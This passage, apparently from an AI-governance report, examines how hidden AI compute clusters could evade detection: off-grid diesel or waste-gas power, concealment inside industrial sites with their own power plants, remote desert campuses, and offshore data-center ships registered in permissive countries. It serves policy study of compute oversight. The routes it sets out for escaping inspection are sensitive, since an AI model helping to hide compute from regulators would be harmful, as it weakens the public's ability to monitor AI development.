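Below about 10 megawatts, an off-grid site could go undetected in both satellite data and grid records. Parshall's search for hidden clusters leaves out off-grid power, and the smallest clusters in that study would be easy to power without the grid. A 26-kilowatt cluster on a diesel generator would burn about 44 gallons a day, at the rate used in the Texas example. Someone would have to deliver that fuel, and neighbors might notice an engine that never stopped. At a remote oil well, an engine could run on waste gas without deliveries and would attract much less attention.

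A hidden cluster could also use the private power plant of an existing factory. Parshall counts about fifty US industrial sites, including refineries, steel mills and chemical complexes, that could conceal 20,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts. About half of these sites generate their own power. The computers would need at least 4,000 square meters of floor space, plus more for cooling, but on a large industrial site they might look like other equipment in satellite images. Inspectors would still have only a short list of sites to visit.

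Moving a data center to a remote site on land affects how hard it is to oversee more than which laws apply to it. A campus in the desert is still subject to the state's permits and courts, and its owner still has to bring in fuel, staff and network cables. But inspectors have to travel farther, and there are fewer local people to tell them what is going on.

Moving a data center offshore can change who has authority over it. A coastal country governs the sea up to 12 nautical miles from shore and has jurisdiction over commercial structures up to 200. A ship on the high seas is mainly subject to the laws of the country where its owner registered it, and no utility or state permitting office would have power over it. An operator could therefore register the ship in a country with no interest in AI rules.

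An underwater or offshore data center can still depend on outside power or fuel. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, powered by a cable from shore. A data center ship with its own generators would need regular fuel deliveries, and generating 300 megawatts for 100 days would take about 50 million gallons of diesel. Anyone could watch the tankers come and go, but normally only the country where the data center ship is registered could order an inspection of it.
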